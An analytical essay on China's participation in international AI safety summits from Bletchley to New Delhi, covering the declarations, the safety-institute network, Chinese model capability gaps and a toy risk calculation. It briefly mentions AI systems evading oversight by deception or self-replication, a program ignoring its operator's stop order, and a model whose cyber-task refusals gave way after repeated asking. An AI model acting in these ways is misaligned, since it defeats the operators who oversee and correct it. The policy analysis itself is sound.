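# China's place in international AI safety talks, and whether such talks should put local industry before distant risks

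## The AI safety summits and the dispute over inviting China

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It was the first intergovernmental summit on the dangers of the most advanced artificial intelligence, and was followed by summits in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, invited China, but some in his Conservative party objected that China would not keep any agreement it made there. Some British businesses complained that the summit focused on remote catastrophes and neglected the AI industry at home.

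### What the summit was for

The summit's subject was frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, a briefing the UK government issued beforehand, defined the frontier by comparison with "today's most advanced models", so a model can drop out of the class just because better ones appear.

Officials picked out two kinds of risk. One was misuse, such as using a model to help carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack. The other was loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. Neither is the same as existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. An engineered disease that killed a hundred thousand people would be a catastrophe without being existential, and a loss of control could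 be as minor as a program that keeps deleting files after its operator tells it to stop. The briefing does not mention extinction, but Sunak raised it in a speech a week before the summit, alongside terrorists building bioweapons, according to *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023). People who complained afterwards that the summit was about the end of the world were describing part of the prime minister's message more than the official scope.

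The government deliberately left out other problems, including misinformation, bias and mass automation. Officials wrote that these were real but belonged in existing forums such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, or in each country's domestic policy. The programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) still included a roundtable on election disruption, bias, crime and global inequality, alongside those on misuse, sudden leaps in capability and loss of control.

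Britain planned a small meeting of about 100 participants. Around 150 representatives came over the two days, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The list of confirmed attendees in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) had 27 governments besides the host, seven multilateral organisations, 46 universities and civil society groups, and 40 companies and industry bodies. Besides the Chinese government, the list included the Chinese technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety.

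### From "like-minded" countries to an invitation

When Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, the plan had no obvious place for China. His spokesman said it would gather "like-minded countries" to shape a regulatory response, but denied that Britain meant it as a counterweight to Chinese or Russian uses of AI, the Manila Bulletin reported. Senior Conservatives were the first to press publicly for China to be invited. In *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak*, Devlin (2023) quoted the chairs of two parliamentary committees. Tobias Ellwood, of the defence committee, compared AI with nuclear power and wanted every major power committed to strict rules from the start. Alicia Kearns, of the foreign affairs committee, wanted Britain to learn more about China's capabilities and to seek common standards.

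Sunak did not yet appear persuaded. A committee of MPs asked him that summer whether the summit would be open to all nations, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has both Russia and China as members. The Independent's *World ‘a long way’ from alliance on AI, Sunak says* reports that he said an equivalent body for AI was a long way off and that talking to like-minded countries was sensible "in the first instance".

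By September the government had changed its mind. Foreign Secretary James Cleverly confirmed the invitation, arguing that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI while excluding one of the leading nations in the technology. Ministers went on repeating this argument. The confirmation came just after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, an allegation he denied. HuffPost UK reported the confirmation and quoted Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, who said that engaging with China "only makes us look weak". Stacey and Milmo (2023), in *Sunak may ban China from half of AI summit amid spying concerns*, reported on 16 September that Sunak was considering a compromise that would keep Chinese officials out of half the event.

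The compromise displeased Beijing too. China Daily, a state-run newspaper, called it ludicrous that a Chinese delegation should wait for "like-minded" countries to make decisions, blamed American objections for the arrangement and told Sunak to offer full participation. Washington made matters worse on 17 October by tightening restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China. The next day President Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed such barriers. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), published two days before the summit opened, judged that China might still withdraw at the last minute.

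Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden confirmed on 26 October that China had accepted the invitation, and said the government would wait and see who turned up, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). The same day, news came that Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, had asked him to cancel the invitation, arguing that no reasonable person could expect China to abide by what it agreed. Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pushed for a tougher line on Beijing, nonetheless told Forrest and Devlin that the invitation was broadly good news, though he said China might look at what everyone else was doing and then go its own way.

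### What China did at Bletchley

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening plenary on 1 November and shared the stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. He told the summit that humans must keep control of AI and that China would work with Western governments to manage the risk, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). Henshall's *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023) reports that he also said all nations have the right to develop and use AI, a remark one American analyst took as a reference to US chip restrictions.

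Wu also defended the open release of AI models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer cannot then take the model back or see what people do with it. Some at Bletchley thought this made such models especially risky, while others valued them for innovation and for letting outsiders study how to make AI safe. Wu was therefore joining an argument that Western participants were already having.

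Accounts conflict over whether China took part in the second day. Forrest and Devlin had written in advance that Britain would not invite Chinese officials that day. Wu appeared in none of the day's public events or photographs, and at the closing press conference a journalist asked Sunak why he had excluded China. A day later, the Chinese science ministry said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reports that a British spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries. Dowden had earlier said that some sessions were for like-minded countries and that China's presence there might not be appropriate.

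Most of the conflict arises because there were two sets of meetings that day. Sunak chaired a small group of governments and companies while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, reconvened her international counterparts. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which records the outcome of Sunak's session, lists ten governments, the European Union and ten companies, none of them Chinese. The "leaders' meeting" in the Reuters headline therefore overstates what the Chinese ministry said. Wu probably attended Donelan's ministerial meeting but not Sunak's. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the American think tank CSIS, supports this reading. It reports that the Korean hosts of the next summit kept the same invitation list and invited China only to the ministerial meeting. Some doubt remains because the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), its summary of the day's roundtables, names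 the chairs but not the countries present.

The split mattered because the two meetings covered different work. Donelan's discussed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel whose members participating countries would name. All the countries in attendance welcomed the report. Sunak's group agreed a plan for governments to test new frontier models before and after release, and to share the results where they safely could. To begin this work, Britain launched the first AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. China was therefore included in the effort to describe the risks but not in the effort to test models for them. Reuters reported that China did not back the testing plan and that its ministry would not say why, so it is unclear whether China had been asked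 to back it.

### What the Declaration commits anyone to

China did sign the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to on the first day. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The declaration is a joint political statement and is not legally binding. A government that ignores it may be embarrassed, but no court or treaty body can hold it to account.

Even as a political promise the text asks for little. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories affirm that people should design, develop and use AI safely. They recognise a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether anyone intends it or not, and name cybersecurity and biotechnology as the areas of greatest concern. Then they resolve to cooperate in order to "identify, understand and as appropriate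 act" on the risks of frontier AI. Their agenda has two parts:

1. to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and keep it current as the models improve;
2. to develop safety policies in their own countries, working together where appropriate, while accepting that approaches may differ with national circumstances and law.

The signatories also promise to support an international network of safety research and look forward to meeting again in 2024. They say companies that develop frontier models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encourage these companies to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The document sets no threshold at which a model counts as too dangerous. It does not commit any government to test models, tell other governments about them or stop anyone from building them, and no body is responsible for checking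 what the signatories do.

The Bletchley text committed its signatories to almost nothing, so China's signature is weak evidence that Beijing will accept real constraints. The text also left the prediction that China would cheat largely untested, because there was almost nothing to violate. The testing plan was more specific about what governments and companies would do, but it too was a statement of intent. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in testing, which leaves them free not to.

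Britain did get agreement on a description of the problem. A fortnight before the summit, Fortune (2023) carried a report on a draft communique in which Britain was pressing countries to accept that AI could cause "catastrophic harm", with cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. All three points are in the final Declaration, which China and the United States both signed. Sunak told reporters that those who opposed inviting China and those who thought it would never agree to anything had both been wrong. The second group was wrong about the Declaration, but China's signature could not settle the objection that it would not keep its word.

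### The complaint about the agenda

While politicians argued about the guest list, other critics said the summit was about the wrong things. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported that trade unions and civil society groups called it a missed opportunity, in part because it put speculative future risks ahead of harms already happening. British startups made a business version of this complaint, the industry-first objection, which holds that international AI talks should serve domestic companies and present needs before remote catastrophic risks. The guest list gave this objection some support, since 20 of the 40 industry organisations on it had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). But British companies also attended, including the chip designer Arm and the security company Darktrace, so the charge of neglect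 has to rest more on what the summit discussed than on who was invited.

### Two questions

Who should be in the talks and what the talks should be about are separate questions, though newspapers in 2023 tended to report them as one quarrel over whether the summit was a good idea. The best evidence that they are separate is how Sunak's position changed. In the summer he wanted a meeting of like-minded countries and told MPs to take existential risk seriously. By the autumn he wanted China there as well, but he had not changed his view of what the talks should be about.

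Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, thought Sunak was right to invite China, because rules could not be called global without Beijing's signature and excluding China would not slow its development of AI. But in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he warned against dwelling on extinction. He argued that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came and had paid less attention to the flawed software behind everyday data theft. Air Street Press' *China has no place at the UK AI Safety Summit*, from a technology investor, took the opposite position to Sunak's in the autumn, opposing the invitation and dismissing the proposals for global AI governance as unserious. On an LSE blog, an academic critic argued that both the range of countries and the range of concerns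 were too narrow for an event that claimed to be global.

Whether to invite China can depend on what the talks are about. If they are about engineered diseases or AI systems that escape control, an agreement without a leading developer would be incomplete, since the harm could start in that country and spread. If they are about helping British companies grow, China's absence matters much less, and inviting it would bring in a competitor. Somebody who favours inviting China because the risks are global is therefore assuming that the talks should address those risks, and needs to defend that assumption as well.

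## What taking part can mean

People who argued in 2023 over including China were mostly thinking of a conference invitation. But a government can take part in international work on AI in at least five ways, some far more demanding than others. It can attend meetings, sign a declaration, do technical work jointly with other governments, keep a standing channel open with one of them, or enter a binding agreement that allows inspections. China and the United States have each done some of these but not others.

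### Five degrees of participation

Attending talks requires very little of a government. It has to send a minister and listen to criticism, but it need not agree with anything it hears. The other participants can hear its position from an official, question it, and meet people they may need to reach later. But an invitation also gives the government some standing, and delegates speak less freely in front of a rival, which is probably one reason Britain kept some of the Bletchley sessions for like-minded countries.

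Signing a declaration makes it harder for a government to contradict itself later, though only its reputation is at stake. A government risks more of that reputation when the text is specific. If it has signed a warning of catastrophic harm from frontier AI, it cannot easily dismiss the danger a year later. Endorsing "trustworthy" AI commits a government to almost nothing, because nobody could show that it had broken its word.

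In joint technical work, information changes hands. Ten countries and the European Union described what this might involve in a Statement of Intent at the Seoul summit of May 2024, which appears in full in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Their list includes:

- sharing information about models, including their capabilities, limitations and risks;
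- monitoring harms and safety incidents;
- exchanging evaluations (tests of what a model can and will do) and data sets, or building them together;
- setting up shared technical resources for safety research.

A government that does these things reveals something about its country's models and how good its testers are. Other governments learn things they would not learn from speeches, and can compare results because everyone is running the same tests. But the knowledge has other uses. For example, a good test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack can also be used to pick the best model for one. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI’s Frontier*, supported inviting China to Bletchley and wanted more cooperation with Beijing, but warned Britain to examine any technical exchange in case it improved China's AI.

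A standing bilateral channel needs only two governments, each of which names the officials responsible and agrees how the other can reach them, so that they can still talk when relations are bad. This takes almost no effort on an ordinary day. The hard part comes after an accident, when a government has to admit to a rival that something has gone wrong, and perhaps reveal a weakness in doing so. The warning gives the rival time to protect itself and makes it less likely to mistake the accident for an attack. The incident channel that the US and China agreed in September 2026 is one example. Singer had recommended something similar for Britain and China, drawing on a statement by Western and Chinese scientists. The recommendation was for a way to convene different countries' AI safety authorities, along with a minimum set of emergency preparations.

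A binding agreement with inspection is the most demanding way to take part. A state accepts legal limits on what it and its companies may do, and lets outsiders it has good reason to distrust check compliance, which could mean opening data centres, records or the models themselves. The other parties can then restrain themselves without having to take its word. No such agreement covers frontier AI. The usual comparison is with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for a body of that type at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by IAPS, an American think tank on AI policy. IAPS thought it unclear how such a body would work in practice. Singer suggested a more modest step that governments could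 take long before anyone agreed to an inspection, which is to pay for independent research into verification, or ways for one party to an agreement to find out whether another is keeping it.

These five run roughly from least to most demanding, but a government does not have to take them in order. Australia joined the text that leaders adopted at Seoul without attending their session, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The next day, China attended the ministers' meeting there but signed nothing.

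### China's record, forum by forum

| Forum | What China did | Degree China reached | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Attended and signed the Declaration | Signature | Attended and signed |
| Seoul leaders' session, 21 May 2024 | Received no invitation | None | Signed the Seoul Declaration and the Statement of Intent |
| Seoul ministers' meeting, 22 May 2024 | Attended but did not sign the Ministerial Statement | Seat | Signed |
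| Paris, February 2025 | Attended and signed | Signature | Attended but did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Sent a small delegation and endorsed the declaration | Signature | Attended and endorsed |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Did not sign the founding statement | None at the founding | Signed it, and convenes the network |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Has a seat as a UN member, and favours multilateral governance | Seat | Has a seat as a UN member, but rejects global governance of AI |

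Governments adopted three texts at the Seoul summit, and China turned down at most one of them. The leaders' session produced the Seoul Declaration and the Statement of Intent annexed to it. China had no chance to refuse either because the organisers had invited it only to the ministers' meeting, as CSIS reported. At that meeting, 27 countries and the European Union signed a Ministerial Statement. China attended but "is not part of the agreements", according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* confirms that Chinese officials joined the day's discussions on safety, but gives no reason why China did not sign.

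The ministers had gone further than the Bletchley signatories. They planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The abilities that worried them included helping non-state groups to acquire chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight by deceiving people or by replicating without permission. They also planned to share evaluation data sets and write testing guidelines together through their AI safety institutes. China had already signed a warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, so it may have objected to the joint technical work. It may equally have objected to a phrase, or to a text that other governments had largely settled among themselves.

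At Seoul, Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer of large AI models, was one of 16 firms that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Each firm promised to publish a framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models and which risks it would consider intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would "not develop or deploy" the model at all. On paper that is a stricter promise than any government made at a summit, but it was voluntary and did not commit the Chinese state to anything. Nearly two years later, IAPS found that several signatories, which it did not name, had yet to publish their frameworks. Zhipu's signature is evidence that one Chinese company was willing to make such a promise, but not that the Chinese government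 would be.

France and India co-hosted the next summit in Paris in February 2025. China was among the sixty governments that signed its closing statement, but Britain and the United States did not sign. The Law Gazette said they had apparently refused for contrary reasons. Britain, by then under a Labour government, agreed with much of the statement but complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Washington gave no reasons, although Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Some observers doubted Britain's explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, found it hard to work out what in the text the government disagreed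 with, and Downing Street had to deny that it was following Trump.

The weakness of the text was a respectable reason not to sign, whether or not it was Britain's real reason. CSIS reported in *France's AI Action Summit* that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had urged countries not to sign because it found the statement extremely vague.

**New Delhi.** A year later, China signed the summit declaration but sent a thin delegation. Vice Minister of Science and Technology Chen Jiachang spoke at the plenary on 19 February 2026, according to I-AIIG (2026), an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing that sent its own people to working group meetings. But in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, a report for Time, Perrigo (2026) described China as "all but absent". IAPS counted fewer Chinese speeches and announcements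 than in Paris, where China had launched a national AI safety association. The summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year, so the thin delegation is poor evidence that Beijing had lost interest.

China endorsed the New Delhi Declaration all the same. So did the United States, whose chief delegate, Michael Kratsios, had said that week, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Endorsing it committed the two countries to very little. In the text published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, the signatories refer to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles", and IAPS noted that these made no reference to frontier AI. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala added their names after the meeting, bringing the total to 91 countries and international organisations, as The Free Press Journal reported in *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026).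 Brookings, in *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), suggested that the American endorsement might show some openness to voluntary cooperation. It might also show only that the United States found nothing in the declaration to object to.

### Does a signature measure participation?

Signatures can be a misleading measure of participation. By that measure, China took a larger part in the Paris summit than Britain, which had started the series, founded the first AI safety institute and signed all three Seoul texts. Britain also signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. In New Delhi, a government that sent a small delegation and one that rejected the whole idea of global governance would both count as full participants.

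A signature is informative only when the text is specific enough to give a government a reason to refuse it. On that view, Seoul is the most interesting case in China's record. China signed general statements at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but did not sign at Seoul, where ministers planned common thresholds and shared tests. This fits the idea that China will join in describing the risks but holds back when the work becomes technical. However, the evidence comes from only four summits, and nobody has explained why China did not sign at Seoul.

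The American record is also a reason not to read too much into the pattern. The United States signed the demanding texts at Seoul but refused the vague one in Paris, after a change of president. A signature can reflect who is in office more than what a state will accept over the long run, which is a reason for caution about American and Chinese signatures alike.

### The institutes' network

The closest thing to joint technical work between governments is the network of AI safety institutes, which grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent. Its founders spoke of a network "among key partners", and China was not one of them. The United States then promoted the network and worked with other members on joint tests of frontier models. It has since renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety", but Brookings reported in March 2026 that the centre still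 convened the network.

This is compatible with Kratsios's speech because participation can take different forms. The institutes compare methods and results but do not tell governments what to do. An administration can therefore object to international rules and still want its engineers to know what British or Japanese testers have found.

China has an institute with the same abbreviation, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI. Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge jointly led a report under the auspices of the World Internet Conference, a body based in China. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) argues for a system centred on the United Nations. Its contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and other Chinese companies, and from universities in Britain and Germany,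 though its writing group came entirely from the conference and Chinese research institutions. The report shows that specialists can work together where their governments do not. It is less clear whether this counts as joint technical work, because writing a policy report together does not require anyone to hand over test results or explain how a model misbehaved, and those disclosures are what make work between institutes both valuable and risky.

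### The United Nations bodies

The UN General Assembly has passed a resolution setting up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's job is to assess evidence. Its 40 members are experts serving in a personal capacity, so no state, including China and the United States, has a seat on it. Singer described the panel as building on the international scientific report that Britain had funded after Bletchley. The Dialogue is a forum for discussing policy, and Brookings expected its first meeting in July 2026.

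Every UN member state has a seat in the Dialogue, so no host has to decide whether to invite China, the rather public problem that caused Sunak so much trouble. But a forum open to everyone cannot choose a small group willing to do difficult work, and it cannot make a reluctant power take part. The reluctant power here is the United States, whose administration has withdrawn from several multilateral organisations, as Brookings noted. IAPS also doubted that UN agencies could keep up with the technology. China's seat therefore lets it join the discussion but gives other countries little assurance about how either of the two leading AI powers will behave.

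### The other missing state

The British dispute of 2023 was only about whether China should take part, and American participation was taken for granted. That assumption was no longer safe after Paris, where the United States did not sign the statement. The United States also rejects in principle the kind of global body that might one day carry out inspections.

For talks about frontier AI, an American absence matters more than a Chinese one. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank, told Perrigo that frontier systems are developed in the US, "a little bit in China, and basically nowhere else". He concluded that other countries have little leverage to force a global conversation. Members of a forum that included every state except the United States would therefore have hardly any authority over the developers of the models they were discussing. Supporters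 of including China argue that an agreement without a leading developer is incomplete, and that argument applies to the United States too. Their opponents face a similar problem, because excluding China does not produce a united group of like-minded countries if the most important of them will not sign.

China and the United States have each been more involved in some AI safety talks than in others, so a yes or no answer to whether a country is "in the talks" leaves out most of the detail. China has attended the large gatherings but was not part of the small technical group when it was founded. The United States was central to that group while limiting its involvement in global institutions, and then agreed on a direct channel with China.

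It also obscures which forms of participation each argument about China applies to. Liz Truss objected that China would not keep its agreements. This is a serious argument against a binding agreement that nobody can check, a problem inspection is meant to address. It is no argument against giving China a seat at a meeting, since guests promise nothing, and it is a weak one against a declaration too vague to break. The fear of espionage or leaked technology is a weak argument against signing a document with China, but a strong one against joint technical work and inspection, where outsiders see things a state would rather hide.

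Arguments for including China also vary. If dangers from AI cross borders, the two leading developers need a way to warn each other, and any limits on dangerous development need to cover both. That does not require China to belong to the institutes' network. A smaller group can improve its tests alone and publish whatever it judges safe to share. Singer, for example, wanted Britain and China to prepare for emergencies together and pay for research on verification, but he wanted Britain to be careful about exchanging technical knowledge.

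## The case for including China

James Cleverly's one-sentence defence of the invitation, which VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* carried, was that Britain could not keep its public safe while excluding a leading AI nation. It compresses an argument with four premises:

1. The gravest harms from frontier AI cross borders.
2. Chinese developers can build systems that cause such harms.
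3. Safety measures that omit those developers leave most of the danger in place.
4. China is likelier to adopt safety measures if it takes part in the talks that produce them.

Politicians who backed the invitation mostly asserted the first and third of these claims. Researchers and commentators supplied most of the evidence about what Chinese developers could build, and most of the reasons for thinking an invitation would change anything. The argument depends on all four claims; if Chinese developers could build nothing dangerous, for instance, it would hardly matter how easily harm spreads.

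### Harms that cross borders

Devlin quoted Tobias Ellwood in June 2023 as saying that a threat from AI "won't be contained by geographical borders". In October, Sunak (2023) told the Royal Society in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that AI "does not respect borders". Neither explained why. Petropoulos gave two reasons in *Without China onside, Sunak’s global AI safety summit will be pointless*, a column for the London business paper City A.M. The effects can cross borders, for example if someone used a model to design a pathogen and started a pandemic. The model itself can also cross borders, because copying it from one computer to another is quick and cheap.

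The second reason applies most clearly to open-weight models, which a developer cannot take back. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can also remove the models' safeguards. A dangerous open-weight model is therefore dangerous everywhere from the day it comes out.

Some advocates of including China said that many AI harms are relatively local. Huw Roberts, an Oxford researcher, was one of six experts in Hüsch's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, published by the defence think tank RUSI. He expected AI governance to consist of piecemeal agreements on particular harms and sectors. He said like-minded countries were already making some of these agreements without China, in forums such as the G7 and the Council of Europe. His case for inviting China concerned only frontier AI.

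Even when a harm crosses borders, a country can sometimes stop it on arrival. Hospitals that fix the flaws in their software are safer from every attacker, whether or not China has signed an agreement. AISI describes the gap between the release of a powerful closed model and that of an equally capable open one as time for defenders to prepare. Relying on national defences is reasonable for cyberattacks but less so for a new pathogen, because vaccines take longer to produce than software patches. It is unclear what a national defence against loss of control would consist of. The need for foreign cooperation is therefore greatest in biology and loss of control, where the evidence about Chinese capabilities is also thinnest.

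### What Chinese developers can build

In 2023 this premise was partly a forecast. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told Henshall that ChatGPT sometimes beat ErnieBot, its equivalent from the Chinese company Baidu, even on prompts in Chinese. He thought that could soon change because Chinese companies were investing so much. The main reason to doubt that was American limits on chip sales. Petropoulos replied that developers were getting about 2.5 times more out of the same chips each year, so a training run that needed 1,000 chips would need only 64 three years later. Garfinkel and Heim, in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, also expected chip controls only to delay China's ability to make high-risk models.

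Better measurements now exist. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private, by an average of four months. Epoch gives each model a score that combines many benchmarks. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Epoch resampled its benchmark data many times and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the samples, a low threshold that favours open models. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months.

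The split between open and closed models only roughly follows the split between Chinese and American ones. Google and OpenAI have released open-weight models, and Alibaba offers some of its models only through its own service. But many of the strongest open models are Chinese. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. It scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, compared with 158.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was released three days later.

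AISI tested two Chinese models in July 2026, though only on cyber skills. They were DeepSeek's V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai. Testers gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and then had them attack simulated computer networks. One network required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In a separate assessment that month, CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, compared GLM-5.2's overall abilities with those of US models.

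| Test | Follower | Lag behind comparable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks | Best open-weight model each day | 4 months on average; 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, overall capabilities | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |

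In these results, the followers are roughly half a year behind, but the trends differ. Epoch's average gap had grown from three months, while AISI's had shrunk from the six to ten months it measured in 2025.

Neither the Epoch figure nor the AISI one shows that a Chinese model could cause a catastrophe. A lag of four months shows how soon a follower reaches the leader's level, but not whether that level is dangerous. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about abilities other than cyber, and said its result could not predict whether open models would match the jumps in cyber ability that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Epoch's index is a general measure that does not single out biology or loss of control. Neither figure covers models that companies have built but not released.

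The true gap may well be larger. Epoch noted that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's newer model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that it beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest tasks in turning software flaws into working attacks. The article suggested that distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, might explain the shortfall.

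If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, they may be able to follow the frontier but not lead it. China would then be a less likely source of an entirely new kind of danger, such as the first system to escape human control. This dependence would matter less for misuse, because a criminal can do the same harm with a capable model regardless of who first developed its abilities.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, drew a different policy from the gap. On 20 November 2026 he said that American laboratories should keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, and that Chinese chips were probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is an alternative to inclusion, but it concedes the premise, since nobody can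 mount an attack with a model that China is unable to build. A lag of years in chips has also not produced a lag of years in models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and the two score within two points of each other. (Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, and Kimi came out five months later.)

The premise therefore looks sound for cyberattacks, with a delay of about half a year, perhaps longer on the hardest tasks. These figures don't prove it for engineered diseases or loss of control.

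### How much danger an outsider leaves

Roberts wrote in Hüsch that any measures to strengthen AI safety would "prove ineffective" without China. Jonathan Berry, then Britain's minister for AI, told City A.M. (*UK minister*) that a world with one method of ensuring safety in China and another everywhere else "would not be safe". Petropoulos thought everyone was only as safe as the least cautious developer allowed.

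Some invented numbers help test these claims. Suppose six developers are building frontier models. Five belong to a safety agreement, and each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster over the next few years. The sixth is outside the agreement and has a 10% chance. The probability that none causes a disaster is 0.99⁵ × 0.90, or about 85.6%, so the probability of at least one disaster is about 14.4%.

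| What changes | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.4% |
| The five insiders halve their risk, to 0.5% each | 12.2% |
| The outsider halves its risk, to 5% | 9.7% |
| The outsider comes down to 1% | 5.9% |

With these numbers, an agreement that halves the risk from all five insiders removes only about 15% of the danger. Calling it "ineffective" is too strong, but most of the danger remains. The outsider would have to do far more in the last row than the insiders would in the second. Even so, halving the risk from the outsider alone would reduce the danger more than halving the risk from all five insiders.

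The result depends on the outsider being much more dangerous than the insiders. If the outsider's risk starts below about 3.5%, reducing it to 1% helps less than halving the insiders' risk. If one of the insiders has the 10% risk and the outsider has 1%, the total is still 14.4%, but halving the insiders' risk reduces it to 7.8%, while eliminating the outsider's risk only reduces it to 13.5%.

Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 is far behind its American rivals on safety, which suggests that leaving China out would be riskier. But the most capable models AISI has tested on cyber skills have always been closed, and the biggest recent jumps came from American companies. If danger grows with capability, the developers most likely to cause a disaster may already be covered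 by any agreement Britain and its allies would write. This is the most serious objection to the premise, because China's absence would then be a secondary problem even if the rest of the argument is right.

The arithmetic also assumes that the risks are independent, so that a disaster at one developer doesn't change the chance of a disaster at another. Suppose all six use similar methods with the same hidden flaw, and the insiders fail only when the outsider does. The total risk is then 10%, and halving the insiders' risk doesn't reduce it. Dependence can also strengthen the case for leaving the outsider out. If it copies the insiders' safety techniques or distils its models from theirs, better safeguards among the five may make the sixth safer even if it isn't included.

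Misuse also breaks the assumption, because attackers can choose which model to use. Roberts gave the example of a model that makes information about biological weapons easier to get. If Western models refuse to provide it and Chinese ones do not, a would-be attacker will use a Chinese model, and the Western refusals will have achieved very little. AISI reported that safeguards barely hindered its cyber tests on the two Chinese models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but complied after the testers asked again a few times. Western safeguards still matter for as long as Western models can do things that Chinese ones cannot, a lead of months on current figures.

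### Does an invitation change what China does?

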